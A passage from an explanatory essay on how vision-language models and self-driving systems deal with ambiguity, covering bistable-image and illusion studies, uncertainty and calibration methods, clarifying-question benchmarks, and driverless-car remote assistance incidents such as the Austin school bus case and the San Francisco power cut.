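Takatsuki and colleagues then looked for the two readings inside the LLaVA models using the logit lens, a method that shows which word the values at a given position would produce if the model stopped at an intermediate layer. Some image tokens from the duck-rabbit gave "bird" and others gave the beginning of "rabbit", and their positions roughly matched the parts of the drawing that support each animal. When the researchers set the tokens for one animal to zero, the probability of that animal in the answer dropped to almost nothing, which shows that the tokens helped cause the answer.

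In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the scores for both animals rose sharply from about layer 20 and competed until the final output. Rotating the image or adding the red circle changed the balance between "bird" patches and "rabbit" patches, and the answer generally changed with it. Verbal hints instead worked by passing information from the words of the hint to the answer position between roughly layers 15 and 20. Shifts in attention towards different patches accounted for only about 3% of the hints' effect when tested directly, though the researchers had expected hints to work this way.

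In another intervention, they copied single image tokens from a side-by-side picture into the ambiguous one. A few of these tokens made the model more likely both to give "2" as the number of objects and to write "and" after the name of the first animal. They were mostly not the tokens that yielded "bird" or "rabbit", so the models seem to represent the number of animals partly separately from the kind of animal. In one of the five models, some tokens affected "and" but hardly changed the count, so the count cannot fully explain the effect on "and".

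On a model-based account of understanding, these findings are some evidence that the models understand the drawing. The network represents both readings, connects each to the appropriate parts of the drawing, and treats them as alternatives for one object. The user sees little of this because the model only answers "duck". People who keep looking at the drawing also see it switch between readings, whereas these models encode a picture once and have no equivalent. Takatsuki and colleagues add that similar reports are not evidence of similar experience.

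### An earlier, less human-like result

Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, found less resemblance between models and people. They tested 29 bistable images on twelve models from six families, including both sizes of LLaVA-1.5. For each image, they compared the probabilities each model assigned to two candidate labels. Most models clearly preferred one label. Changes in brightness and tint made little difference, although rotation did. Most models kept similar preferences even when the strongest settings left only a monochrome image, so those preferences probably depended more on the words than on the drawing.

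Two versions of the model BLIP-2 learned from the same pictures and captions but contained different language models, and their preferred interpretations of some images were almost opposite. Wording could also affect which interpretation models preferred. For a drawing that can be seen as a face or a beggar, replacing "beggar" with the rarer word "panhandler" strongly shifted their preference towards the face.

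Panagopoulou and colleagues also repeated, with models, an experiment in which 70 people had looked at eight versions of the image that can be seen as a vase or two faces. People tended to see the vase when the faces formed a continuous background, but the models did not. For most of the other images, the models were compared with only three students, so the comparison is rough.

The two studies agree that models usually settle on one reading and that rotation can change it. They mostly disagree about how human-like this is, partly because they measured different things. Panagopoulou and colleagues asked whether models and people favour the same reading, while Takatsuki and colleagues asked whether the same changes push both in the same direction. A model could respond to a beak much as people do and still start with a stronger preference for "duck" than they do. Some of the 2024 models also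 passed only 32 or 64 image tokens to the language model, compared with more than 500 for LLaVA-1.5, so they may have lost detail that people use.

### Illusions that are not there

Training data can also supply an answer that the picture contradicts. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, took ten famous illusions and made a lookalike of each without the trick, such as an ordinary duck in place of the duck-rabbit, or two lines that really are unequal. Of the eight models tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini were the best at recognising real illusions, but they also reported most of the lookalikes as illusions. When the prompt began "In the following visual illusion", they reported all or nearly all of the lookalikes as illusions. They also reported illusions in some plain control pictures, which Ullman included only to check that the models could do basic tasks such as comparing two lines.

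In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on 15 models, including GPT-5, three Claude models, two Gemini 2.5 models and several Qwen models. One of their 27 illusions was the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. They altered illusion images so that the usual answer became wrong, for example by making the two circles different sizes. They also made control versions without the surrounding shapes. Each question came in two opposite forms ("Are they the same?" and "Are they different?"), and a model got credit only if it answered both correctly.

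GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the original illusions and 4.5% on the altered ones. On the controls, it went from 96.6% to 52.2%. Sun and colleagues divide the fall on the illusions by the fall on the controls:

R = (91.7 − 4.5) / (96.6 − 52.2) ≈ 1.97

GPT-5's accuracy therefore fell about twice as far when the picture resembled a famous illusion. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy fell by about the same amount with or without the resemblance. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on the altered illusions (50.7%) than on the originals (45.5%). Each model averaged about 48% across original and altered illusions, so the averages alone would not show these differences.

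Memory is only part of the problem, since GPT-5 also lost 44 points on the controls. Sun and colleagues then told the models to "ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully". On illusions of size, this raised GPT-5's accuracy by 64 points for altered pictures and lowered it by 84 points for originals. They interpret the gain as a sign that the model can detect the change once it stops relying on memory. But a model that had simply switched from answering "same" to answering "different" would show the same pattern.

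According to *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026), a later competition required entrants to get VLMs to judge seven kinds of classic illusion by what is in the picture, without retraining the models.

The newest models in Sun and colleagues' test date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so these percentages do not describe the best systems of late 2026. The same method can still be used to test those systems. The answer "this could be a duck or a rabbit" about the famous drawing should count in a model's favor only if the model also correctly identifies an unambiguous picture of a duck.

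### Ambiguity and ignorance

A person may hesitate over a drawing because it could show either of two animals, or because they do not know what the animals look like. Researchers make a similar distinction for models. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the situation itself, so more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge.

One way to separate them is to train several models on the same task, called an ensemble, and compare their predictions. The comparison uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities p is:

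H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 bits when one answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. If E stands for the average over the members of the ensemble, then:

H[E p] = E[H(p)] + I

The left side is the total uncertainty, the entropy of the averaged prediction. E[H(p)] is the average of the members' individual entropies, which estimates the aleatoric part. I is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member. It measures how much the members disagree and estimates the epistemic part.

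Here are three ensembles, each with two members, looking at the same drawing:

| Member A: duck / rabbit | Member B: duck / rabbit | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 80% / 20% | 20% / 80% | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |

All three averages are 50/50, so the total uncertainty is always one bit. When both members assign 50% to each animal, their predictions agree that the drawing is balanced between the two. When one assigns 100% to duck and the other 100% to rabbit, at least one is overconfident. We can detect this only by comparing their predictions, because each prediction shows no uncertainty by itself.

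A single model cannot provide this comparison. With only one member, the average prediction is that member's prediction, so I is zero no matter how little the model has learned. If the model gives duck and rabbit 50% each, the drawing may be ambiguous, or the model may never have learned to tell the two animals apart. Asking it the same question many times does not help, because all the answers come from the same probabilities. Word probabilities also mix uncertainty about the animal with uncertainty about which word to use. A model that identifies a duck with high confidence may still divide its probability between "duck", "bird" and "mallard".

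Ensembles can also fail to detect ignorance. If every member learned from pictures with the same gap, they may all confidently give the same wrong answer, and the value of I will again be close to zero.

A model can often resolve aleatoric uncertainty without more training. If it is unclear which of two men a user means, the model can find out by asking, whereas extra training photographs would not help. If the model instead lacks knowledge, the user's reply may not help, and the model would do better to decline or pass the case to someone who knows.

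### Calibration and prediction sets

Developers can check whether a model's confidence is accurate on average even without an ensemble. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should get about 80% of answers right when it is 80% confident. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right at 90% confidence and 60 of another 100 right at 60% confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 percentage points for the first group and zero for the second. The average gap, known as the expected calibration error, is 10 points.

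Calibration is weak evidence of how well a model can distinguish between images. If half the pictures in a set show ducks and half show rabbits, a model that assigns "duck" a probability of 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help separate the ducks from the rabbits. The duck-rabbit itself has no correct answer to score against, though one could compare the model's probabilities with the proportion of people who report each animal.

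Good calibration does allow a simple rule for abstention, which means declining to answer when the evidence is insufficient. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and abstaining scores 0. A model that is right with probability p should then answer only if

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

If a mistake costs four points, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% confident.

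Conformal prediction is another way to express doubt, and it produces a set of possible answers. The developer runs the model on labelled examples that it did not train on, and gives each example an error score of 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct answer. Suppose nine examples have these scores, in order: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.85. To get sets that contain the right answer at least 80% of the time, the developer takes the score at position (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.60. For each new question, the set includes every answer with an error score of 0.60 or less, meaning a probability of at least 0.40.

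If the model gives "duck" a probability of 93% for a new picture, the set of candidate answers contains only the duck, and the model can answer. If it gives "duck" 52% and "rabbit" 45%, the set contains both, so the model could list them or ask. If it splits its probability among four animals and none reaches 40%, the set is empty, which is a reason to abstain.

The 80% guarantee is an average over many cases, and it requires new pictures to come from the same source as the nine examples. It can fail on pictures from a different source, where a warning would be most useful. A set can also contain two animals either because the drawing is ambiguous or because the model hasn't learned to distinguish them, and we can't tell which from the set alone.

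### Answer, list, ask or abstain

Sometimes it is better to answer an ambiguous question directly than to ask what the user means. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and interrupting the user with a question subtracts 0.2. If a photograph shows four cars and the user is equally likely to mean any of them, guessing earns 0.25 points on average, while asking earns 0.8, assuming the user's reply makes clear which car they mean. If one car fills most of the picture and is 90% likely to be the intended one, a direct answer earns 0.9 on average, which is more than the 0.8 from asking.

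Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how much asking clarifying questions helps in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*. Their ClearVQA benchmark covers unclear references, questions that leave out what the user wants to know, and misspelt words that change the meaning. They took clear questions with known answers and used GPT-4 to make them ambiguous, so they knew what each question was meant to ask. Volunteers then checked the test questions. GPT-4 also played the user and could reply only "yes" or "no" to the model's questions. After three unsuccessful attempts, the model had to answer the original question.

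Jian and colleagues trained two LLaVA-1.5 models to ask when a question was ambiguous and answer when it was clear. On the ambiguous questions, the larger model's accuracy score rose from 31.9 to 37.9. It scored only 31.6 when it had to answer without asking, so almost all of the gain came from the exchange with the user. Replacing the exchange with a caption of the picture gave 33.3, which suggests that the user's replies contributed something a caption could not.

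They also mixed clear and ambiguous questions to see when models would ask for clarification. GPT-4o asked for clarification on 44% of the ambiguous questions, and 71% of its requests were for ambiguous ones. For the larger trained model, these figures were 54% and 94%.

A related benchmark, VAGUE, tests whether a model can resolve an ambiguous expression using the visual context, according to Jang and Kim. Their own dataset, AQuA, tests the choice between different responses. It has 3,600 test items, divided equally among four levels of ambiguity. GPT-5 wrote the questions, human annotators checked them, and GPT-5-mini judged which kind of response each model gave. Its judgements matched human ones in 98.5% of a sample of 400. The table shows how often models gave the expected kind of response, in per cent:

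| Model | Clear question | Vague wording, obvious object | Two or three candidates (list them) | Many candidates (ask) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 with instructions | 94.6 | 59.0 | 10.7 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.0 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 99.1 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B with instructions | 99.8 | 5.9 | 17.1 | 46.1 |
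| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 97.1 | 0.1 | 33.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B after training on AQuA | 99.6 | 77.0 | 82.2 | 86.3 |

The instructions described the four possible strategies and told the model to choose among them. Without these instructions, GPT-5 almost never treated the question as ambiguous by listing candidates or asking for clarification, although 98.4% of its responses were faithful to the picture.

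The very low scores for vague questions about an obvious object are probably misleading. The example answers in that column indicate how the context shows what the question refers to, such as "this" meaning the hot dog. A correct answer without that indication seems to be treated as a response to a clear question, so it earns no credit here, even though it would satisfy a user. The last two columns are better evidence, but people often disagreed about when to list possibilities and when to ask for clarification.

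Training on 3,600 further examples greatly improved the choices of a model with 3 billion parameters. It chose much better than GPT-5 did, and it kept most of this ability on photographs from another collection. But only 81% of its responses were faithful to the picture, well below GPT-5's figure. It could also answer only about a prominent object. Asked "What color is this?" about a picture that included sky, rocks, grass and a horse, it gave the colour of the horse.

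Riedler and colleagues changed the response without retraining the model. Their method, AmbiSteer, starts from pairs of responses to the same picture and question, one that takes account of the ambiguity and one that commits to a single reading. For each pair, they record the numbers h⁺ and h⁻ that the two responses produce inside the model, and average the differences:

v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

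The researchers add αv to the model's internal numbers, h, while it writes a new answer. A positive α encourages asking or listing, and a negative α discourages it. They tested this on Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2, three open models with about 8 billion parameters each.

Steering alone did little. On ClearVQA, Qwen3-VL asked for clarification in 3% of ambiguous cases with steering, 44% with an instruction and 92% with both. But the combination also made the models ask for clarification or list possibilities when the question was clear. Averaged over the three models and both datasets, they responded this way to 86.4% of ambiguous questions and 66.3% of clear ones.

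AmbiSteer therefore adds a classifier that predicts whether a question is ambiguous and sets the sign of α to match. This lowered the rate of unnecessary asking and listing to 17.0%, while the rate of asking and listing on ambiguous questions fell only to 73.6%. The models handled 77.0% of questions appropriately, up from 59.0%. The classifier used Qwen3-VL's internal numbers for all three models, so whether InternVL3.5 or Molmo2 asked a question depended partly on Qwen3-VL.

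A suitable response could still contain errors. A human annotator checked samples of the AQuA responses, including 50 of each model's responses to ambiguous questions. For each model, 26 to 31 of the 50 listed the possibilities and described them correctly, while another 9 to 16 listed possibilities but got facts wrong.

None of these three studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The newest model was GPT-4o in Jian and colleagues' study and GPT-5 in Jang and Kim's, while Riedler and colleagues, writing in November 2026, used only small open models. The results show that capable models have committed too readily to one interpretation and that training can change this, but not how often today's best models make the same mistake.

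### What a clarifying question shows

Suppose a picture shows one man holding an umbrella and another holding a newspaper, and a user asks what the man is holding. "An umbrella" will be the right answer about half the time, even if the model never registered the second man. The model can ask "Do you mean the man on the left or the one by the bench?" only if it finds both men, treats the question as applying to either, and picks out a difference the user can recognise. Unlike a correct guess, a well-chosen question is therefore evidence that the model has represented both alternatives.

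Correct guesses about people can also come from associations. In *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) showed 37 models 100 ambiguous social scenes and asked about people's intentions. All the models beat chance, and GPT-4o came close to human accuracy. But none beat chance at working out how a group of objects looked from a doll's position. Gao and colleagues suggest that models may infer intentions from links between settings and actions, without modelling another person's point of view. Those models are now old, but such links could still explain a correct guess whenever the setting makes the right answer likely.

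A sceptic can reply that asking may be a trained habit, and several results support this. *CLUE* (Abrini and Chetouani, 2026) points out that every conversation in InViG, a dataset for teaching robots to clarify instructions, contains at least one question. A model that learns only from such conversations will ask even when the instruction is clear. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 33.3% at listing candidates in AQuA partly because it tends to say it is unsure and offer several options, whether or not the question is ambiguous. A general question such as "Which one do you mean?" also requires much less of a model than one that names the two men.

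People also learn to ask questions, so a habit isn't meaningless just because training produced it. It matters more whether the habit depends on the ambiguity or on something that often accompanies it. In AQuA, the clear questions avoid words like "this" and the most ambiguous pictures contain at least five prominent objects, so a model could do quite well by detecting vague words and crowded scenes.

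Abrini and Chetouani came closer to ruling this out. They trained versions of a small VLM, PaliGemma 2, to detect ambiguous instructions. When the instruction was to detect "the apple" in a picture of two apples, the model's attention peaked on both, but for "the red apple" it concentrated on one. A detector that used these attention maps correctly classified 73% of instructions about photographs unlike its training data, and a version that generated "yes" or "no" reached 83%. Each of the 100 photographs came with one ambiguous and one clear instruction, so a detector based only on how crowded the scene was would have scored 50%. Both versions could still have relied on the wording, since an extra adjective often makes an instruction clear. To rule that out too, a test would have to keep the words "the apple" and remove one of the apples from the picture.

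## How self-driving systems act when a scene is ambiguous

Self-driving systems have to choose an acceptable action before they have determined which interpretation of a scene is right, and sometimes they never determine it. When a user asks a VLM about "the apple" in a picture of two, the model can reply with a question, and nothing happens until the user answers. But a car in traffic is moving while its software is still interpreting a worker's wave, and braking, creeping forward and standing still all affect the people around it.

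### From sensors to predictions

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a robot as running a loop of seeing, thinking and acting. The robot extracts information from its sensors, uses it to estimate the state of its surroundings and choose an action, and then moves, which changes what it senses next. The parts of the loop run at different speeds. In their drone example, object detection runs about 30 times a second, the path planner 10 times and the flight controller 200 times. In a car with the same arrangement, the brakes can respond smoothly while a slower component is still processing the meaning of an arm movement.

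According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar supplies the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. The car also carries a detailed map, which Waymo treats as another input, a kind of memory. In the roadworks example, the map shows that the lane behind the cones normally carries oncoming traffic, but it doesn't show the cones, so the software has to combine the map with what the sensors currently detect.

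Detection software turns the sensor data into a list of objects with confidence scores. For the worker, it might give "person" 0.99 and "person directing traffic" 0.8. (The figures in this example are illustrative.) The high score for "person" doesn't establish what the worker's gesture means. If the detector passed on only its most likely label, the later stages would have no record of any alternative.

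The system then predicts several possible futures for each road user. The worker may stay by the cone, step into the lane or walk towards the digger, and an oncoming car may stop for the cones or drive through. That makes six combinations. Ten road users with three possible futures each would make 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. A planner can't examine that many in detail several times a second, so it has to concentrate on those that are likely or especially dangerous.

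### Choosing before the answer is known

Contingency planning is a compromise between preparing only for the most likely future, which would sometimes leave the car unprepared for what happens, and allowing for every conceivable future, which might keep it from ever moving. The planner searches for a first stretch of driving that is acceptable in all the futures included in the plan, followed by a separate branch for each. The car commits only to the shared stretch. By the time it reaches the point where the branches divide, it has new information and has usually replaced the plan several times.

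Suppose the car is travelling at 8 metres per second, about 29 km/h, and is 30 metres from the first cone. With gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared, it needs this distance to stop:

v² / 2a = 8² / (2 × 2) = 16 metres

If the car keeps its speed, it has 1.75 seconds, or 14 metres, before it must brake or commit to driving through. If it slows to 4 metres per second straight away, it can then stop in 4 metres and has about 5.5 seconds to decide. Slowing down suits both readings of the wave and triples the time in which the worker might turn round.

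At the end of that time the car has to go or wait, and it may still have only a probability to work with. Say the wave means "go" with probability 0.7. Going when the worker meant something else costs 100, because the car might hit somebody, and waiting when the worker did mean "go" costs 5, because it holds up traffic. Correct choices cost nothing. The expected costs are:

going: 0.3 × 100 = 30

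waiting: 0.7 × 5 = 3.5

"Go" is the likelier reading, but waiting is much the better choice. If p is the probability that the wave means "go", going becomes better only when

100(1 − p) < 5p, or p > 100/105 ≈ 0.95

The rule for when a VLM should abstain has the same form.

Now the worker turns to face the car and waves again. Suppose workers who mean "go" are ten times as likely to do this as workers who mean something else. The odds that the worker means "go" rise from about 2.3 (0.7/0.3) to about 23, a probability of 0.96. Going now has an expected loss of 4.1 and waiting has one of 4.8, so the car should follow the cones.

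With these penalties, the car should wait whether the probability is 0.3, 0.7 or 0.94. It can act safely without deciding what the wave means, so a bystander who sees it wait learns very little about how the software interpreted the worker. The bystander learns more if the car moves off after the second wave but not the first, because its behaviour then depends on what the worker did.

### When stopping is dangerous

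The calculation favours waiting on the assumption that an unnecessary wait does little harm. On a freeway, with fast traffic coming up behind, an unnecessary stop might carry a penalty of 80 instead of 5. The threshold for going then falls to 100/180, or about 0.56. At the original probability of 0.7, going still has an expected penalty of 30, but waiting has one of 56, so the car should go despite a 30% chance that it has misread the signal. Because both actions are now risky, caution no longer makes up for poor interpretation, and only reading the scene better would bring a real improvement.

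Waiting can also become more harmful while the car stands still. A five-second pause in an empty street does little harm, but if a fire engine arrives behind the car, the same pause may delay a rescue. The system has to detect the fire engine, revise its estimate of the harm from waiting, and find somewhere to go. If it keeps using the old estimate, it will go on waiting because it will still calculate that waiting is the best option.

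When a self-driving system cannot continue safely, it seeks a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. For developers, this typically means pulling off to the side of the road, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven American companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. For example, if nobody answers a request for help from one of Aurora's driverless lorries, the lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The senator's office points out that this approach assumes the vehicle can get off the road without human guidance.

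A car might instead stop in a freeway lane, just short of the shoulder. Waymo has a tool for this that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. Waymo told the senator in a February 2026 letter that staff had used it only in training. The company otherwise rules out remote driving, so this exception suggests that it takes the danger of stopping in the wrong place seriously.

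### Adding a vision-language model

Conventional detectors learn to recognise a fixed list of object types, and a planner works with shapes, speeds and rules. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, argue that this design suits ordinary traffic better than scenes with improvised signs or a pedestrian hesitating at the kerb, where the right action depends on context. A VLM can supply some of that context, but engineers have to decide where in the system to use it and how much influence to give it.

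One design by Greer and colleagues uses CLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image. For each camera frame, the software takes the score for a phrase such as "hazard on the road" and subtracts the score for "normal driving scene". If the difference passes a threshold, the software raises a warning, without needing to identify the hazard. Another design fed a VLM's numerical summary of the whole scene directly into a path planner, but this did not make the paths more accurate. Such a summary may show that there are roadworks ahead but lose the position of each cone, which a planner needs.

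Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with a fast part and a slow part. The fast part, the sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and identifies objects and their properties. The slow part is a VLM that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and then adapted to driving. A slide in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) also lists text prompts among the inputs and rationales among the outputs. Both parts feed a third, the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car.

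Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that the fast part breaks the scene into dozens of objects, while the VLM processes it as a whole. Waymo's example is a vehicle on fire. The lanes past it may be clear, so a system that checked only for free space could drive through, but the VLM can send a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. It can also provide "hints" about a police officer's hand signals. But Waymo considers VLMs too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to drive by themselves.

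A separate validation layer in the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said that even the best models "still hallucinate", which is one reason not to rely on a single model. The validation layer can catch a path that would hit the worker. It is harder to see how it could catch a misreading of the worker's wave, because a path through the cones may be physically clear even if the worker didn't want the car to take it.

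Waymo has also researched a simpler design, in which one network both interprets the scene and chooses the path. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* presents EMMA, a model of this kind based on Gemini. It takes camera images, a route command such as "turn left" and the car's recent motion, and outputs the points the car should drive through next.

NVIDIA, the American chip company, takes a similar approach in its Alpamayo models. The first of them, which *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes, is a vision-language-action model. It receives pictures from several cameras, a record of the car's recent motion and, optionally, text such as a navigation instruction. It then builds up a sequence in which each item depends on the ones before it:

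[images, motion history, reasoning, path]

The reasoning is a short written explanation of what the car should do and why. The path has 64 points, one for each tenth of a second, so it extends 6.4 seconds ahead. The action expert, a specialised part of the model, generates accelerations and curvatures and computes the points from them, which keeps the path within what a car can physically do. For instance, braking at 2 metres per second squared reduces the speed from 8 to 7.8 metres per second between one point and the next.

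NVIDIA's training labels tie each explanation to a specific driving decision. Annotators chose at most one decision about speed, such as yielding, from a list of seven, and at most one about sideways movement from a list of eight. They then named only the things that had caused the decision, and marked their forecasts of what other road users would do as having low or high uncertainty. They could cite only what was visible before the decision, because someone who has watched the whole clip may explain the car's braking by an event that happened only afterwards. The paper contrasts this with labels from older collections, such as "Please follow his instructions" for a construction worker. At the roadworks, the difficult part would be working out what the instructions are, which that label leaves out. NVIDIA's lists include yielding and stopping but not asking a human for help, so such a request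 would have to come from another part of the system.

A car may not act for the reason given in its written explanation. The researchers had to train the model specifically to make its paths agree with its explanations, which raised their measure of agreement by 37%. Even perfect agreement would not show that the explanation produced the path. An engineer could test this by changing the explanation from "the worker is waving us through" to "the worker is signalling to the digger" and checking whether the path changes.

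In road tests, the model took 99 milliseconds to respond, during which a car moving at 8 metres per second travels about 80 centimetres. This appears to conflict with Waymo's view that VLMs are too slow for real-time control. However, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), the versions NVIDIA has published are meant for data centres. Carmakers use them as teachers to train smaller models that run in the vehicle, and NVIDIA expected the first production cars with such models around late 2026 or early 2027. Waymo also uses larger teacher models to train its onboard models. In both cases, a large model's performance on ambiguous scenes is only indirect evidence of how the car can handle them.

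The newest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and accepts input from up to seven cameras. NVIDIA says it can also output just a decision, such as "yield", "stop" or "change lanes", and leave a conventional planner to work out the path. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* reports that NVIDIA pairs its learned driving software with a parallel "classical safety stack" under a safety system called Halos. Both companies therefore surround the model with other software, and a car's safe response to a strange scene may depend as much on that software as on the model.

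### Asking a person

When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, it can send a request to a remote assistance agent. Some requests are simple, such as whether the car is clean, while others ask the agent to suggest a path round an obstacle. The agent supplies a fact or a suggestion, which the car's software can use or reject. The agent does not watch the car beforehand or steer it. The exchange takes a few seconds on average. Most of that time is spent by the person looking and replying, since the median transmission delay each way is about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad.

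Waymo's letter describes a case in which an agent suggested a route and the car waited to take it because a cyclist was about to cross, so neither handled the scene alone. Tesla, by contrast, told the senator's office that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. The human may then be both interpreting the scene and driving.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. That ratio can work only if most cars need no help most of the time, but it doesn't show how often they get help. All seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their staff intervene. Waymo did say that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before an agent answers, and that they may request help even when they could confidently proceed.

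A remote agent can also misjudge an ambiguous scene. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, and its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

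The car was right to stop when it was uncertain, and it would have been safer if it had kept waiting. Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. That assurance is more plausible when the car can check the advice itself, as when it rejects a suggested path because its own sensors show a cyclist there. If it asks whether a bus's signals are active because it can't tell, it has much less basis for rejecting the answer. A check against traffic law wouldn't help either if it relied on that answer, since passing a bus with inactive signals may be legal.

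### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. A dark signal is a mild ambiguity, and the standard solution is to treat the junction as a four-way stop. Waymo's cars could do this, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request to a human agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the reply.

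In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that this caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

A small change in demand can produce long waits. If 70 agents each answered two requests a minute, together they could handle 140. They would keep up with 130 requests a minute, but at 160 the queue would grow by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars would be waiting, and the newest would wait just over two minutes. Waymo has not published the real rates for that evening. Its capacity for these requests was probably lower than in this example, because its agents serve several cities and each handles only the kinds of request they are certified for.

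Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The filing counts stops, and some cars must have stopped more than once, so SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, overstates the number of cars when it refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Some of the stops were not at dark signals. In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it.

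Waiting caused harm that evening. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had started the power cut. The city's emergency managers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The expected-cost calculation was for a single car, but here hundreds of cars faced the same ambiguity at once, so every wait lengthened the queue for the others and filled more of the street. A commentator writing for Stanford CIS noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Such a jam may be hard to clear if remote assistance handles each car separately.

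Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The 7,000 crossings support his view, as does the fact that Waymo could have ended its service sooner. But the two kinds of failure are not entirely separate here, because the rule that made cars wait for an answer was part of their design. Waymo says it adopted these confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment and had to adjust them to the size of its fleet.

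Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, and ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a Waymo manager as saying that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights. A person driving past several streets of dark windows would probably work out that the power was off and expect the next signal to be dark too. Waymo instead gives the cars that conclusion from outside. This should make them safer and less of an obstruction, but if they behave better in the next power cut, that won't be evidence that the onboard model has learned to draw the conclusion itself.

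### Who or what resolved the ambiguity?

Safe behaviour is evidence only about the system that produced it, which may be the trained model alone, the car with its map and other outside information, or the car and a human together. If the car at the roadworks uses its map to determine that the cones lead into an oncoming lane, part of that interpretation came from the people and vehicles that surveyed the street earlier. In Austin, the car detected that it needed an answer, and the human supplied it. If the roadworker walks away and the car then drives on, the ambiguity has disappeared without the car or a human resolving it.

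Companies could settle many such cases from their records. Waymo logs every exchange between a car and an agent, but a count of requests alone would be misleading. Some requests come from cars that could have proceeded anyway, and most get no human answer in time to affect what the car does. The 96% figure for the power cut doesn't help either, because a car that drove on by itself may first have received a human's confirmation. Waymo notes in its filing that it isn't always possible to be certain the agent's help was necessary without an expert review of each stop.

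Senator Markey asked for a more useful figure, the proportion of remote sessions in which human input changes the vehicle's driving plan. Combined with the number of sessions per mile, it would show roughly how often a person's reading of a scene replaced the car's. Waymo's reply gave neither number. Until a company publishes both, an outsider who sees a driverless car handle a confusing junction well cannot tell whether the car or a remote worker interpreted the scene.

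## Why learned systems fail outside their training data

Even if a car's own software found the way through a confusing junction, it might not manage a junction unlike those it had learned from. Learned software often does badly in unfamiliar conditions, partly because of what it is trained to do.

### Training reduces an average

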